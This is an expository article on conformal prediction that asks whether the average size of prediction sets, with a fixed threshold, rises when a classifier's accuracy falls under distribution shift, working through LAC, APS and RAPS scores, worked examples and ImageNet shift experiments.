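# Whether average conformal set size tracks accuracy loss under distribution shift

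## What is a conformal prediction set, and why was its size proposed as a warning sign?

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. It might label a biopsy benign or cancerous, or place a loan applicant in one of several risk grades. Its accuracy is the share of inputs it labels correctly. Organisations measure accuracy on labelled data before they deploy a classifier, but it can fall later if the inputs change, for example when a hospital buys a different scanner or a different kind of person starts applying for loans. Nobody can count the mistakes until the correct labels arrive. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, says in a guide for financial firms that this takes weeks or months, because compliance reviews take time and a credit outcome unfolds over the life of the loan. *Sequential harmful shift detection without labels* makes the same point about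 medical diagnosis.

A change in the inputs is much easier to detect. Tuwani and Beam (2023), in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, trained classifiers to tell which of two hospitals a patient came from, and these reached an average AUROC of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they took models that predict death in intensive care and moved them from one hospital to another, performance fell in 87% of the evaluations but not in the rest. An alarm that goes off at every change would therefore sometimes go off when performance had not fallen. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model* (2021) argues that a sensible alarm must catch harmful shifts and ignore benign ones, and Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, still describe knowing when to retrain without labels as an open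 challenge.

A conformal classifier returns a set of labels for each input instead of a single label, and the labels in the set can be counted as soon as the input arrives. The proposal is to monitor the average count and treat a rise as a sign that accuracy is falling.

### From scores to sets

Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of the method, sits on top of a finished classifier. It needs one further batch of labelled examples, the calibration data, which the classifier did not see in training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the recipe:

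1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is larger when label y fits input x worse according to the model.
2. Compute the score of the true label for each of the n calibration examples.
3. Take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of these scores as the threshold q̂. Here α is the error rate that the user will tolerate, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label. Each label whose score is at most q̂ goes into the prediction set C(x).

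Only the second step uses true labels.

Suppose a classifier labels animal photographs as cat, dog, fox or wolf, and is calibrated on nine photographs with α = 0.2. Its final layer, the softmax, gives each label a probability, and the four probabilities sum to 1. A label's score is 1 minus its probability. Suppose the true labels of the nine photographs received probabilities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.72, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.12. Their scores are 0.03, 0.05, 0.09, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.88. Since (9+1)(1−0.2) = 8, the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.70, so the prediction set for a photograph includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30.

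Suppose the model now classifies three new photographs. For photograph A it gives cat 0.92 and no other label more than 0.05, so the set is {cat}. For photograph B it gives cat 0.48, dog 0.41, fox 0.08 and wolf 0.03, so the set is {cat, dog}. For photograph C it gives the four labels 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22. None reaches 0.30, so the set is empty. This last result looks odd because the model is least certain about C, yet C has the smallest set.

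The score in this example is called LAC (THR in some papers), after *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* by Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016). They proved that if the probabilities are the true ones, applying a single cut-off to them gives the smallest expected set size of any rule with the same error rate. The cut-off can produce empty sets when the required coverage is low, when the classes are well separated, or when an input fits none of the classes.

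Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, objected that LAC applies the same cut-off to easy and hard inputs alike, and so tends to miss the true label too often on the hard ones. Their alternative, adaptive prediction sets or APS, adds up the probabilities from the top label down to the label in question. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) then added a penalty on low-ranked labels, which gives RAPS. With p_y for the softmax probability of label y, the scores are

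$$s_{\mathrm{LAC}} = 1 - p_y, \qquad s_{\mathrm{APS}} = \sum_{j:\,p_j \ge p_y} p_j, \qquad s_{\mathrm{RAPS}} = s_{\mathrm{APS}} + \lambda \max(0,\ \mathrm{rank}(y) - k_{\mathrm{reg}}).$$

The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty, and the top k_reg labels receive no penalty. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026) uses λ = 0.01 and k_reg = 1 by default. With these values, the label ranked 101st receives a penalty of 1.00, which equals the sum of all the label probabilities. In a problem with a thousand classes, this excludes the long tail of barely plausible labels that APS would include.

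The average set size depends a lot on the choice of score. Suppose the APS threshold, which is calibrated separately, is 0.90. The running totals for photograph C are 0.28, 0.54, 0.78 and 1.00, so C gets three labels, compared with none under LAC. Photograph B gets two. Photograph A, the easy one, gets none because its top label scores 0.92. Angelopoulos and Bates avoid this empty set by also including the label at which the running total reaches the threshold, which makes the set sizes 1, 3 and 4 for A, B and C. Romano and colleagues decide at random whether to keep that label. For the same model and photographs, the average set size is therefore 1.0 under LAC, about 1.7 under the strict form of APS and about 2.7 under Angelopoulos and Bates's version.

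### The coverage guarantee and what shift does to it

Coverage is the share of inputs whose prediction set contains the true label. Step 3 uses that rank because it guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α, on average, for any classifier, however inaccurate. If no two scores are equal, coverage also stays below 1 − α + 1/(n+1), so the sets are hardly larger than they need to be.

The nine calibration scores and the score of the new photograph's true label form a list of ten. If the examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution, the new score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. The true label is in the set if its score is among the eight smallest, which happens with probability 8/10. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) also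 presents the method as a permutation test, which is this same argument about ranks.

"On average" includes an average over possible calibration sets, so the coverage from any one threshold can differ from the target. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with a thousand calibration examples and a target of 90%, a single threshold typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%. Nine examples would be far too few in practice, because their formula gives a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points.

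The argument about ranks no longer holds under distribution shift. If the new photographs come from another source, their true labels may have systematically higher scores than the calibration examples had, and then the probability is no longer 8/10. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for independent data, the loss of coverage is at most twice the total variation distance between the source and target distributions (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event). A distance of 0.05 therefore lowers coverage by at most ten percentage points. The paper also proves a sharper bound that uses only the distributions of the scores, so a change in features that the model ignores and that are unrelated to the label does not reduce coverage.

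Such a bound limits the loss but doesn't predict it, and actual losses vary a lot. Sharma and Dutta computed APS thresholds on ordinary ImageNet photographs with a 90% coverage target, then applied them to ImageNet-A, a collection of images selected because they fool classifiers. Coverage was 82%, 74% and 65% for the three image models they used. In Tuwani and Beam's hospital transfers, standard conformal sets for the mortality task missed their 90% target in 63% of evaluations.

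Several different things go under the name of shift:

- **Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs while the relation between input and label stays the same.
- **Corruption shift** is degradation of the inputs by noise, blur and the like, usually in graded steps of severity. It counts as covariate shift as long as the degraded image still determines its label as the clean one did.
- **Subpopulation shift** is a change in the proportions of groups that were already in the source data. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a disease model with a calibration set of half infants and half adults, which then meets 5% infants and 95% adults. They file it under covariate shift, and it is both.
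- **Label shift** is a change in how common the classes are, while each class goes on looking as it did.

The relation between input and label can also change, for instance when doctors revise the definition of a disease so that the same scan has a different correct label.

Some of these cases can be repaired. Under covariate shift, one can reweight the calibration scores to resemble the new data, which gives a new threshold and usually larger sets. The monitoring proposal instead involves keeping the source threshold and observing how the sets change. From here on, "fixed threshold" refers to this arrangement.

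### Three numbers that need not agree

Accuracy, coverage and average set size are easy to confuse. Suppose the animal classifier, with its LAC threshold of 0.70, produces the following results on ten photographs.

| Photographs | Labels in each set | Top-ranked label | True label in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | right | yes |
| 1 | 1 | wrong | no |
| 2 | 2 | right | yes |
| 1 | 2 | wrong | yes |
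| 1 | 0 | wrong | no |

Accuracy depends only on the top-ranked label and is 70%. Coverage is 80% because one set contains the true label ranked second. The average set size is 12/10 = 1.2.

If three of the five photographs in the first row instead show some other animal, and the model's probabilities stay the same, accuracy drops from 70% to 40% and coverage drops to 50%. The average set size is still 1.2, because calculating it doesn't involve the true labels. If instead the original ten photographs keep their true labels, but a second label's probability rises just above 0.30 on three of those five while the first label remains the most probable, the average set size rises to 1.5 and accuracy stays at 70%.

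Something close to the first variation has happened with real patients. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), two models for chronic kidney disease returned one-label sets for at least 99% of the patients in a new population, but coverage was about 24%, against a target of 90%.

### Why size looked like a warning

The proposal is still plausible, given how classifiers are expected to behave. When an input is hard, a reasonable model spreads its probability over several labels, so more of them clear the threshold and the set grows. If a shift makes inputs generally harder, average set size should rise as accuracy falls.

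Papers on conformal prediction often treat set size as a sign of the model's uncertainty. Angelopoulos and Bates write that it "gives you an indicator of the model's certainty", and Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) write in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* that "larger sets signal greater uncertainty". But Angelopoulos and Bates also warn that the coverage guarantee does not imply larger sets for harder inputs. If the scores were random noise, the sets would be random samples of the labels, just large enough to reach the target coverage, and the guarantee would still hold. Any link between size and difficulty therefore has to come from the classifier's scores.

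In pathology the link held up quite well. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, treated empty sets and sets with several labels as unreliable predictions for a human to check. On ordinary prostate biopsies, the method flagged 22% of cases, and the underlying model alone was wrong in 2% of cases. On biopsies with rare kinds of tissue, the figures were 80% and 25%. However, the share of flagged cases is a different measure from average set size. An empty set and a two-label set are both flagged, but their average size is 1, the same as for two single-label sets.

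Researchers soon extended the idea from single cases to whole batches. Kompa, Snoek and Beam proposed the width of prediction sets as a proxy for shift. The 2022 workshop paper *Engineering Uncertainty Representations to Monitor Distribution Shifts* used conformal results to monitor unlabelled data, and *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift* (2022) tried to estimate performance from such results. AWS states the idea most plainly, calling average set size a "label-free monitoring metric" that "rises as an output-side symptom of drift". Its guide recommends tracking it alongside a direct test on the inputs and shows how to attach an automatic alarm to the metric.

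In the guide's demonstration, Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, answers multiple-choice questions with four options on subjects such as marketing and econometrics. The LAC threshold, calculated from 306 calibration questions, was 0.85, so the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. The average set size was 1.62 and accuracy was 80.0% on a first batch of questions. On a later batch, to which AWS had added 40 difficult questions, the average set size rose to 2.28 and accuracy fell to 62.1%.

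AWS chose the difficult questions by taking those on which the model was least confident. When no option has a high probability, the rest of the probability is spread over the other options, and more of them exceed 0.15. Much of the rise in set size therefore came from how the questions were chosen. The fall in accuracy did not, and it shows that this model was wrong more often where it was less confident. The demonstration could not test whether a new scanner or a new patient population also lowers a model's confidence where it raises the error rate.

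If the threshold is computed on source data and then kept fixed, does average set size rise when accuracy falls and stay the same when accuracy does not fall?

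## What determines the average set size once the threshold is fixed?

With q̂ fixed, average set size is a simple count. Take the score of every label for every input in the batch, count the scores that are at most q̂, and divide by the number of inputs. With K labels, and Y for the true label of input X,

$$\text{average size} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P\big(s(X,k) \le \hat q\big), \qquad \text{coverage} = P\big(s(X,Y) \le \hat q\big).$$

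The true label appears only in the formula for coverage, so nothing in the definition of average size forces it to follow accuracy.

Sadinle and colleagues had already written the expected set size as a sum over labels. In *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets*, Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth (2024) pooled the scores of all labels into one distribution, which sums to K because each input contributes one score for each of the K labels. They proved that, for a given threshold q̂, the expected size is the amount of this distribution at or below q̂. A shift can therefore change the average size only by moving scores across q̂. For example, if the LAC threshold admits labels with a probability of at least 0.60, the average size doesn't change when a top label's probability drops from 0.99 to 0.65.

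It helps to split the count into right and wrong labels. A set contains the true label or it doesn't, so the right labels contribute exactly the coverage:

$$\text{average size} = \text{coverage} + \text{average number of wrong labels per set}.$$

When a model gets worse, its prediction sets tend to lose true labels and gain wrong ones. The average set size rises or falls depending on which effect is larger.

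In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) report coverage and average set size for the image collections MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in ten and a hundred classes). They set the threshold for 80% coverage on the original images, then altered the images' appearance and added increasingly strong noise. Subtracting coverage from average set size gives the average number of wrong labels per set.

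| Images | Noise strength | Coverage | Wrong labels per set | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| MNIST | 1.6 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 3.77 | 4.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4.28 | 4.95 |
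| CIFAR-100 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 4.45 | 5.01 |

Prediction sets gain wrong labels on all three datasets, but average set size nearly halves on MNIST and rises by about a tenth on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it changes by only 0.08 even though coverage falls from 76% to 30%, because wrong labels replace right ones almost one for one. An alarm triggered by a rise in average set size could have gone off only on CIFAR-100.

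### With two classes, α sets the direction

For two classes and the LAC score, we can work out exactly which direction the average set size moves. A label enters the set when its softmax probability is at least τ = 1 − q̂. Let m be the larger of the two probabilities, so the other is 1 − m.

If τ is above one half, the two labels cannot both reach it. The set contains the top label when m ≥ τ and is empty otherwise. If τ is one half or less, the top label always gets in, and the second label joins it when 1 − m ≥ τ. So

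$$\text{average size} = \begin{cases} P(m \ge \tau) & \text{if } \tau > \tfrac12,\\[2pt] 1 + P(m \le 1-\tau) & \text{if } \tau \le \tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

When confidence falls, m moves towards one half, which lowers the average set size in the first case and raises it in the second. In both cases, the average set size depends only on the top softmax probability, just as average confidence does.

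Ignoring rounding and ties, which case applies depends on whether accuracy on the source data exceeds 1 − α. The model gets a calibration example right when the true label has a probability above one half, and so a score below one half. The threshold q̂ is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of the true labels' scores. If the model gets at least ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ calibration examples right, q̂ is below one half and τ is above it. If it gets fewer right, τ is at most one half.

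The choice of α therefore also determines whether the average set size rises or falls after a shift. Suppose a two-class model gives its top label a probability of 0.99 on 70% of the source inputs, 0.85 on 20% and 0.60 on 10%, and is right exactly as often as these probabilities imply. After a shift, the probabilities are still correct, but the shares are 40%, 30% and 15%, and the remaining 15% of inputs have a top probability of 0.55.

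| | Source | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 82% |
| Average size with a 90% target (τ = 0.60) | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Coverage with a 90% target | 92% | 74% |
| Average size with a 95% target (τ = 0.40) | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| Coverage with a 95% target | 96% | 95% |

With the same model, shift and loss of accuracy, the average set size rises at a 95% coverage target, as expected under the monitoring proposal, but falls at a 90% target. In the second case, an alarm set to catch increases does not go off.

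Both cases occur in ordinary data. Dhillon and colleagues trained random forests on public datasets and built sets with a 90% target, once with LAC and once with a cruder score, which is 0 for the label the model predicts and 1 for every other label. The crude score gives one label per set if the model gets enough calibration examples right, and all the labels if it does not, so its average set size shows whether accuracy is above or below the target. The results on their five two-class datasets follow the rule. On APSFailure (faults in trucks) and BankMarketing, the crude score gave an average of 1.00, and LAC gave 0.93 and 0.99. On Adult, CardDefault and MagicGamma, the crude score gave 2.00, and LAC gave 1.11, 1.25 and 1.07. They did not shift the data, but by the formula above, a loss of confidence would shrink the sets on the first two datasets and enlarge them on the other three.

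An average set size below one is unavoidable when an accurate model is calibrated to a modest coverage target. Calibration keeps coverage on source data from going far above or below 1 − α. If a model is almost never wrong and the target is 80%, about a fifth of the sets must miss the true label, and nearly all of those must be empty. In *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021), which used a different conformal method, almost 19% of the sets for a breast cancer dataset were empty at the 80% target and none contained both labels.

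Sadinle and colleagues proved that a two-class problem cannot produce both empty sets and two-label sets, even if each class has its own cut-off. Because the two probabilities sum to 1, a two-label set requires cut-offs t₁ and t₂ with t₁ + t₂ ≤ 1, while an empty set requires t₁ + t₂ > 1.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) treats an empty set as a sign of novelty, meaning an input unlike the training data, and a two-label set as a sign of ambiguity. This distinction fails for LAC with two classes, because the same input can get either set depending on α. An input with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 gets an empty set at τ = 0.60 and a two-label set at τ = 0.40. The paper also observes that an empty set is always an error and a full set never is, which remains true here. This is why coverage in the example falls sharply with the 90% target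 and hardly changes with the 95% target.

The rule also explains the image results. Instead of LAC, Siahkali and colleagues used a score equal to the largest competing logit minus the label's own logit (logits are the model's raw outputs before the softmax). Only the predicted label can have a negative score, so the same count works for any number of classes. If source accuracy exceeds 1 − α, then q̂ is negative and each set has at most one label. If q̂ is positive, every set includes the top label, so the average size is at least one. The averages for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are below one and fall as noise increases. On CIFAR-100, where the average starts at 4.52, the sets can grow.

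### With more classes, LAC sets can grow and then vanish

In this example, a four-class model has a LAC cut-off of τ = 0.30 and a separately calibrated APS threshold of q̂ = 0.92. The table shows the set sizes for a confident output, an undecided one and a uniform one under the three commonly used versions of APS. Ties are broken at random.

| Softmax probabilities | LAC | APS, strict rule | APS, crossing label kept | APS, randomised (mean) |
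|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.45, 0.35, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3.7 |

As the output flattens, the LAC set grows from one label to two and then becomes empty, as it did for the animal photographs. The sets from all three versions of APS keep growing.

APS can return an empty set if it drops the label that takes the running total past q̂. The strict rule always drops that label, so the most confident inputs get empty sets. Angelopoulos and Bates keep it, so the set always contains the top label. The algorithm in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* does the same for RAPS unless the user turns on randomisation. In Romano and colleagues' randomised version of APS, the chance of dropping the label depends on how far the total overshoots q̂. With a top probability of 0.6 and a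 q̂ of 0.5, the set is empty one time in six.

Varying the temperature shows more clearly how set sizes change between the table's rows. Dividing a model's logits by a constant T above 1 flattens its probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. Neither changes the order of the labels, so accuracy stays the same. For the undecided output in the table, temperatures of 0.25, 1, 4 and 8 give LAC sets of 1, 2, 1 and 0 labels, and strict APS sets of 1, 2, 3 and 3. At T = 4 the top probability is 0.305, and only that label clears the cut-off. At T = 8 it is 0.278, and no label does. A LAC set with one label can therefore come from a model that is nearly sure or from one that is close to guessing.

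Whether the sets eventually become empty depends on how τ compares with 1/K, the probability each label gets when the output is completely flat. Sadinle and colleagues showed that no set is empty if τ is 1/K or lower. In that case, flattening can only add labels, because a label below 1/K gains probability as the temperature rises and one above 1/K never drops below it. If τ is above 1/K, every label ends up below τ and the set size goes to zero.

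When the model is right, the true label has the highest probability, which is at least 1/K. By the same count as in the two-class case, a classifier whose source accuracy exceeds 1 − α has a cut-off above 1/K, barring ties, so its sets will be empty when its outputs are flat enough. A model with accuracy below 1 − α can also have a cut-off above 1/K. This can easily happen with a hundred classes, where 1/K is only 0.01.

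The AWS demonstration had four answer options and a cut-off of 0.15. Because this cut-off was below 1/K (0.25), no set could be empty, and flatter outputs could only raise the average set size. With a lower coverage target and a cut-off above 0.25, the same low-confidence questions could have had empty sets, which would have lowered the average.

LAC set sizes also have an upper limit. If a set contains N labels, each with a probability of at least τ, their probabilities sum to at least Nτ. That sum cannot exceed 1, so N ≤ 1/τ. With τ = 0.20, a thousand-class model never returns more than five labels, whatever the input, and an alarm that triggers at an average set size of six would never go off. APS has no such limit, and its sets can contain all K labels. In experiments by Dhillon and colleagues on a dataset of 26 letters, the same random forests gave an average set size of 0.97 with LAC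 and 2.49 with APS.

APS is the safer choice if the average set size should rise as the model becomes less sure. Flattening the predicted probabilities lowers the total for the top label, the top two, the top three and so on, so at a fixed q̂ at least as many running totals stay within the threshold. The same argument covers RAPS because its penalty depends only on rank. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) found that higher temperatures typically enlarge APS and RAPS sets even when the threshold is recomputed each time. This is a harder test because flattening also lowers the true labels' running totals, and therefore the threshold. If the model is wrong but still confident, its outputs do not flatten and the sets stay small under any of these scores.

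### What is guaranteed to rise, and what a low average proves

One might hope that theory guarantees a rise at least for an ideal model, whose probabilities are correct before and after the inputs deteriorate. The two-class example already rules this out for LAC, since its probabilities were correct throughout and the average fell from 1.00 to 0.85. Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, identify the quantity that does behave as hoped. They charge each set one unit per label, plus 1/λ if it misses the true label, and prove that with correct probabilities the LAC set with cut-off λ has the lowest expected charge. Someone with a sharp photograph could always blur it and then act on the blurred version, so blurring cannot reduce the lowest achievable charge. It follows that

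$$\text{average size} + \frac{1 - \text{coverage}}{\lambda}$$

cannot fall when the inputs lose information. In the example, with λ = 0.60, this sum rises from 1.13 to 1.28 while average size falls.

A monitor cannot compute the second term, because it requires true labels. Zhang and Bates also connect set size alone to information. On 11 classification problems, degraded features generally did not produce smaller sets than intact ones once the calibration sample was large enough. But they recalculate the threshold from labelled data for each version of the features, which returns coverage to about 1 − α, so the lost information has to affect set size. With a fixed threshold, it can instead cause the sets to miss more true labels.

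There is one thing a monitor can establish without labels. An empty set never contains the true label, and a set that isn't empty has at least one label. Therefore

$$\text{coverage} \;\le\; P(\text{set is not empty}) \;\le\; \text{average size}.$$

If the average set size is below 1 − α, so is coverage. For the observed batch, this follows from arithmetic and needs no assumption about the shift or the model. A claim about future inputs must also allow for sampling error.

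On MNIST, this check works at every noise level in the table. The average set sizes of 0.73, 0.45 and 0.41 are all below the coverage target of 0.8, so an operator without labels could have concluded that the sets were missing too many true labels. The check never works on CIFAR-10, because the average set size stays at 0.83 or above, which is consistent with meeting the target, while actual coverage drops to 30%.

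The share of empty sets is a sharper test for lost coverage than the average size. Suppose the target is 90% coverage, a quarter of the sets are empty, and the rest have two labels each. The average size is 1.5, which looks unremarkable, but coverage cannot exceed 75%. Counting empty sets takes no extra work, but the test is useless with any version of APS that always keeps the top label, because then no set is empty.

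Any signal the average set size gives about accuracy loss also depends on keeping the threshold fixed. Siahkali and colleagues recomputed the threshold on the shifted images, using the model's own predictions in place of the missing labels. They proved that, with their score, the expected size is then ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1) under any shift. In the experiments, the average size stayed between 0.79 and 0.81 throughout, while coverage on MNIST fell from 78% to 33%.

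Coverage can fall without accuracy falling. If a two-class model has τ = 0.60 and its temperature is raised until no top probability exceeds 0.59, every set is empty, so the average set size and the coverage are both zero. The model still ranks the same label first for every input, so its accuracy is unchanged.

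## Does average set size rise when images are re-collected, redrawn or selected to be hard?

With a fixed threshold, average set size can rise or fall under shift, so only experiments can show what usually happens. Kasa and Taylor (2023) ran the first large test in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*. They used six classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. With half of the ImageNet validation photographs, they computed thresholds for LAC, APS and RAPS at a 90% coverage target. They then applied the same thresholds to the other half, the "clean" photographs, and to seven shifted datasets, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

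Three of the datasets contain new images. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 photographs collected by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible. ImageNet-R has 30,000 drawings, cartoons and other renderings of ImageNet classes. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs that people can recognise but a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, misclassifies. The other four datasets are the validation photographs with altered brightness, altered contrast, Gaussian noise or motion blur, and the results for each are averaged over five levels of severity.

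Two of the six models, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, are convolutional networks, the older design. The other four are transformers, a small (S) and a larger (B) version each of ViT and DeiT. The ViT models were pre-trained on a much larger image collection than ImageNet, while the DeiT models were trained on ImageNet alone.

Under shift, average LAC set size rose in 33 of the 42 combinations of model and shift and fell in nine, according to the detailed results in Kasa and Taylor's appendix. All nine falls involve transformers, and four involve ViT-B, the most accurate model in the study. LAC's coverage fell below 90% in all 42 combinations. Kasa and Taylor concluded that coverage falls and average set size rises for every method and architecture, which is right about LAC's coverage but needs qualifying for its set size.

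| Images | ResNet-50: accuracy | LAC size | DeiT-B: accuracy | LAC size | ViT-B: accuracy | LAC size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.1% | 2.05 | 83.8% | 1.24 | 84.6% | 1.19 |
| V2 | 63.2% | 2.46 | 73.3% | 1.34 | 74.0% | 1.22 |
| R | 36.2% | 3.37 | 53.4% | 1.01 | 56.8% | 0.95 |
| A | 0.03% | 3.08 | 38.8% | 1.41 | 43.1% | 1.20 |
| Brightness | 65.0% | 2.52 | 79.0% | 1.30 | 79.3% | 1.22 |
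| Contrast | 35.7% | 2.66 | 72.9% | 1.13 | 65.1% | 1.04 |
| Gaussian noise | 32.9% | 2.94 | 68.8% | 1.28 | 67.4% | 1.16 |
| Motion blur | 36.2% | 3.10 | 63.0% | 1.34 | 66.6% | 1.16 |

The monitoring proposal works about as intended for ResNet-50, since every shift lowers accuracy and enlarges the sets. It fails badly for ViT-B, which loses almost half its accuracy on ImageNet-A while its average set size rises only from 1.19 to 1.20. On ImageNet-R, ViT-B loses 28 percentage points of accuracy and its average set size drops to 0.95, so at least 5% of its sets are empty.

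Splitting the average set size into right and wrong labels explains the difference. On clean photographs, ViT-B's sets contain an average of 0.90 right labels and 0.29 wrong ones. On ImageNet-A they contain 0.49 and 0.71, so the gain in wrong labels almost exactly offsets the loss of right ones. On ImageNet-R they contain 0.58 and 0.37, so the average set shrinks. ResNet-50's sets also lose right labels on ImageNet-R, from 0.90 to 0.50, but their wrong labels rise from 1.15 to 2.87, so the average set grows.

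### Re-collected photographs

ImageNet-V2 is the fairest test among the natural shifts because it has the same thousand classes as the calibration data and nobody chose its images to be strange. It is also the closest to what an operator might see in an ordinary year. LAC sets grew for all six models, but the size of the increase is a problem.

| Model | Accuracy lost on V2 (points) | Rise in average LAC size |
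|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.0 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-152 | 11.1 | 0.29 |
| DeiT-S | 10.6 | 0.19 |
| ViT-S | 11.0 | 0.11 |
| DeiT-B | 10.5 | 0.10 |
| ViT-B | 10.6 | 0.03 |

The last five models lose nearly the same amount of accuracy, but average set size rises about ten times as much for ResNet-152 as for ViT-B. An operator could not convert a rise into an accuracy loss without knowing how the model behaves. A rise of 0.03 is also hard to detect. If individual set sizes have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is plausible for an average near 1.2, the average over a batch of a thousand images has a standard error of 0.016, about half the rise.

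A stricter coverage target seems to make average set size a stronger signal of accuracy loss, at least for a ResNet. In a separate experiment, Kasa and Taylor retrained the final layer of a ResNet-50 and used LAC with a 99% target. Average set size rose 58%, from 32.2 labels on clean photographs to 50.8 on V2, while accuracy fell 12 points. With the 90% target, the ResNet-50 in the main study lost 13 points and its sets grew by only 20%. A second version, trained with a penalty on large sets, had smaller sets, but their average size rose by a similar proportion, from 29.9 to 47.0. They ran this experiment only on ResNet-50, so it doesn't show whether a 99% target would make set size a useful signal for a model like ViT-B.

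### How closely size follows accuracy for each model

The values below are rank correlations between a model's accuracy loss and its average set size across the eight datasets, including the clean photographs. A correlation of +1 means that the two measures put the datasets in the same order, and −1 means that they put them in reverse order. The correlations were calculated from Kasa and Taylor's table and do not appear in their paper.

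| Model | Clean accuracy | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | +0.62 | +0.40 | omitted |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | +0.83 | +0.52 | omitted |
| DeiT-S | 81.3% | +0.49 | −0.17 | +0.98 |
| ViT-S | 81.3% | 0.00 | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| DeiT-B | 83.8% | +0.17 | +0.50 | +0.69 |
| ViT-B | 84.6% | −0.49 | +0.64 | +0.90 |

With only eight datasets, a rank correlation would have to be above about +0.74 or below about −0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level, even if the datasets were independent. They aren't, because four of them are altered copies of the same validation photographs. Removing a single dataset can also change the correlation substantially. For DeiT-S with LAC, it rises from +0.49 to +0.99 when ImageNet-R is left out.

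The difference between the LAC correlations for ResNet-50 and ViT-B is more robust than either correlation alone. Without ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, which have fewer classes, the correlations become about +0.8 for ResNet-50 and −0.8 for ViT-B.

Clean accuracy can't fully explain why better models seem to give worse signals in the LAC column, because DeiT-S and ViT-S have the same clean accuracy and behave differently. Under altered contrast, DeiT-S loses 12 points of accuracy and its average LAC set size rises from 1.42 to 1.61. ViT-S loses 26 points, yet its average set size falls from 1.37 to 1.25. Both are small transformers, but they differ in their pre-training data and training procedure.

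The kind of shift also affects set size. DeiT-B has almost the same accuracy on V2 (73.3%) as under altered contrast (72.9%), but its LAC sets grow from an average of 1.24 on clean images to 1.34 on V2 and shrink to 1.13 under altered contrast.

Kasa and Taylor also plot set size against accuracy for different models on the same images, and there the relation looks much more consistent. On ImageNet-R, for example, more accurate models always have smaller LAC sets, from 3.37 labels on average for ResNet-50 down to 0.95 for ViT-B. Yet all four transformers have smaller sets on ImageNet-R than on clean photographs. The comparison between models can help someone choose one, but monitoring tracks one model over time, so it depends on how that model's set size changes when the images change.

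### APS and RAPS do better, with some odd results

The results broadly fit the expectation that APS and RAPS sets grow as a model's outputs flatten. APS sets grew in 40 of the 42 combinations. RAPS sets grew under every shift for all four transformers. For ViT-B, the worst case for LAC, the average RAPS set size rose from 1.54 labels on clean photographs to 1.89 on V2, 3.20 on ImageNet-R and 3.13 on ImageNet-A. On this evidence, RAPS is the better choice for monitoring a transformer.

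However, the size of the rise is a poor guide to how much accuracy falls. For DeiT-B, altered contrast lowers accuracy by 11 points and raises the average RAPS set size from 1.59 to 4.37. ImageNet-A lowers the same model's accuracy by 45 points, but the average reaches only 3.27. The difference is larger with APS, whose sets average 216 labels under altered contrast and 31 on ImageNet-A.

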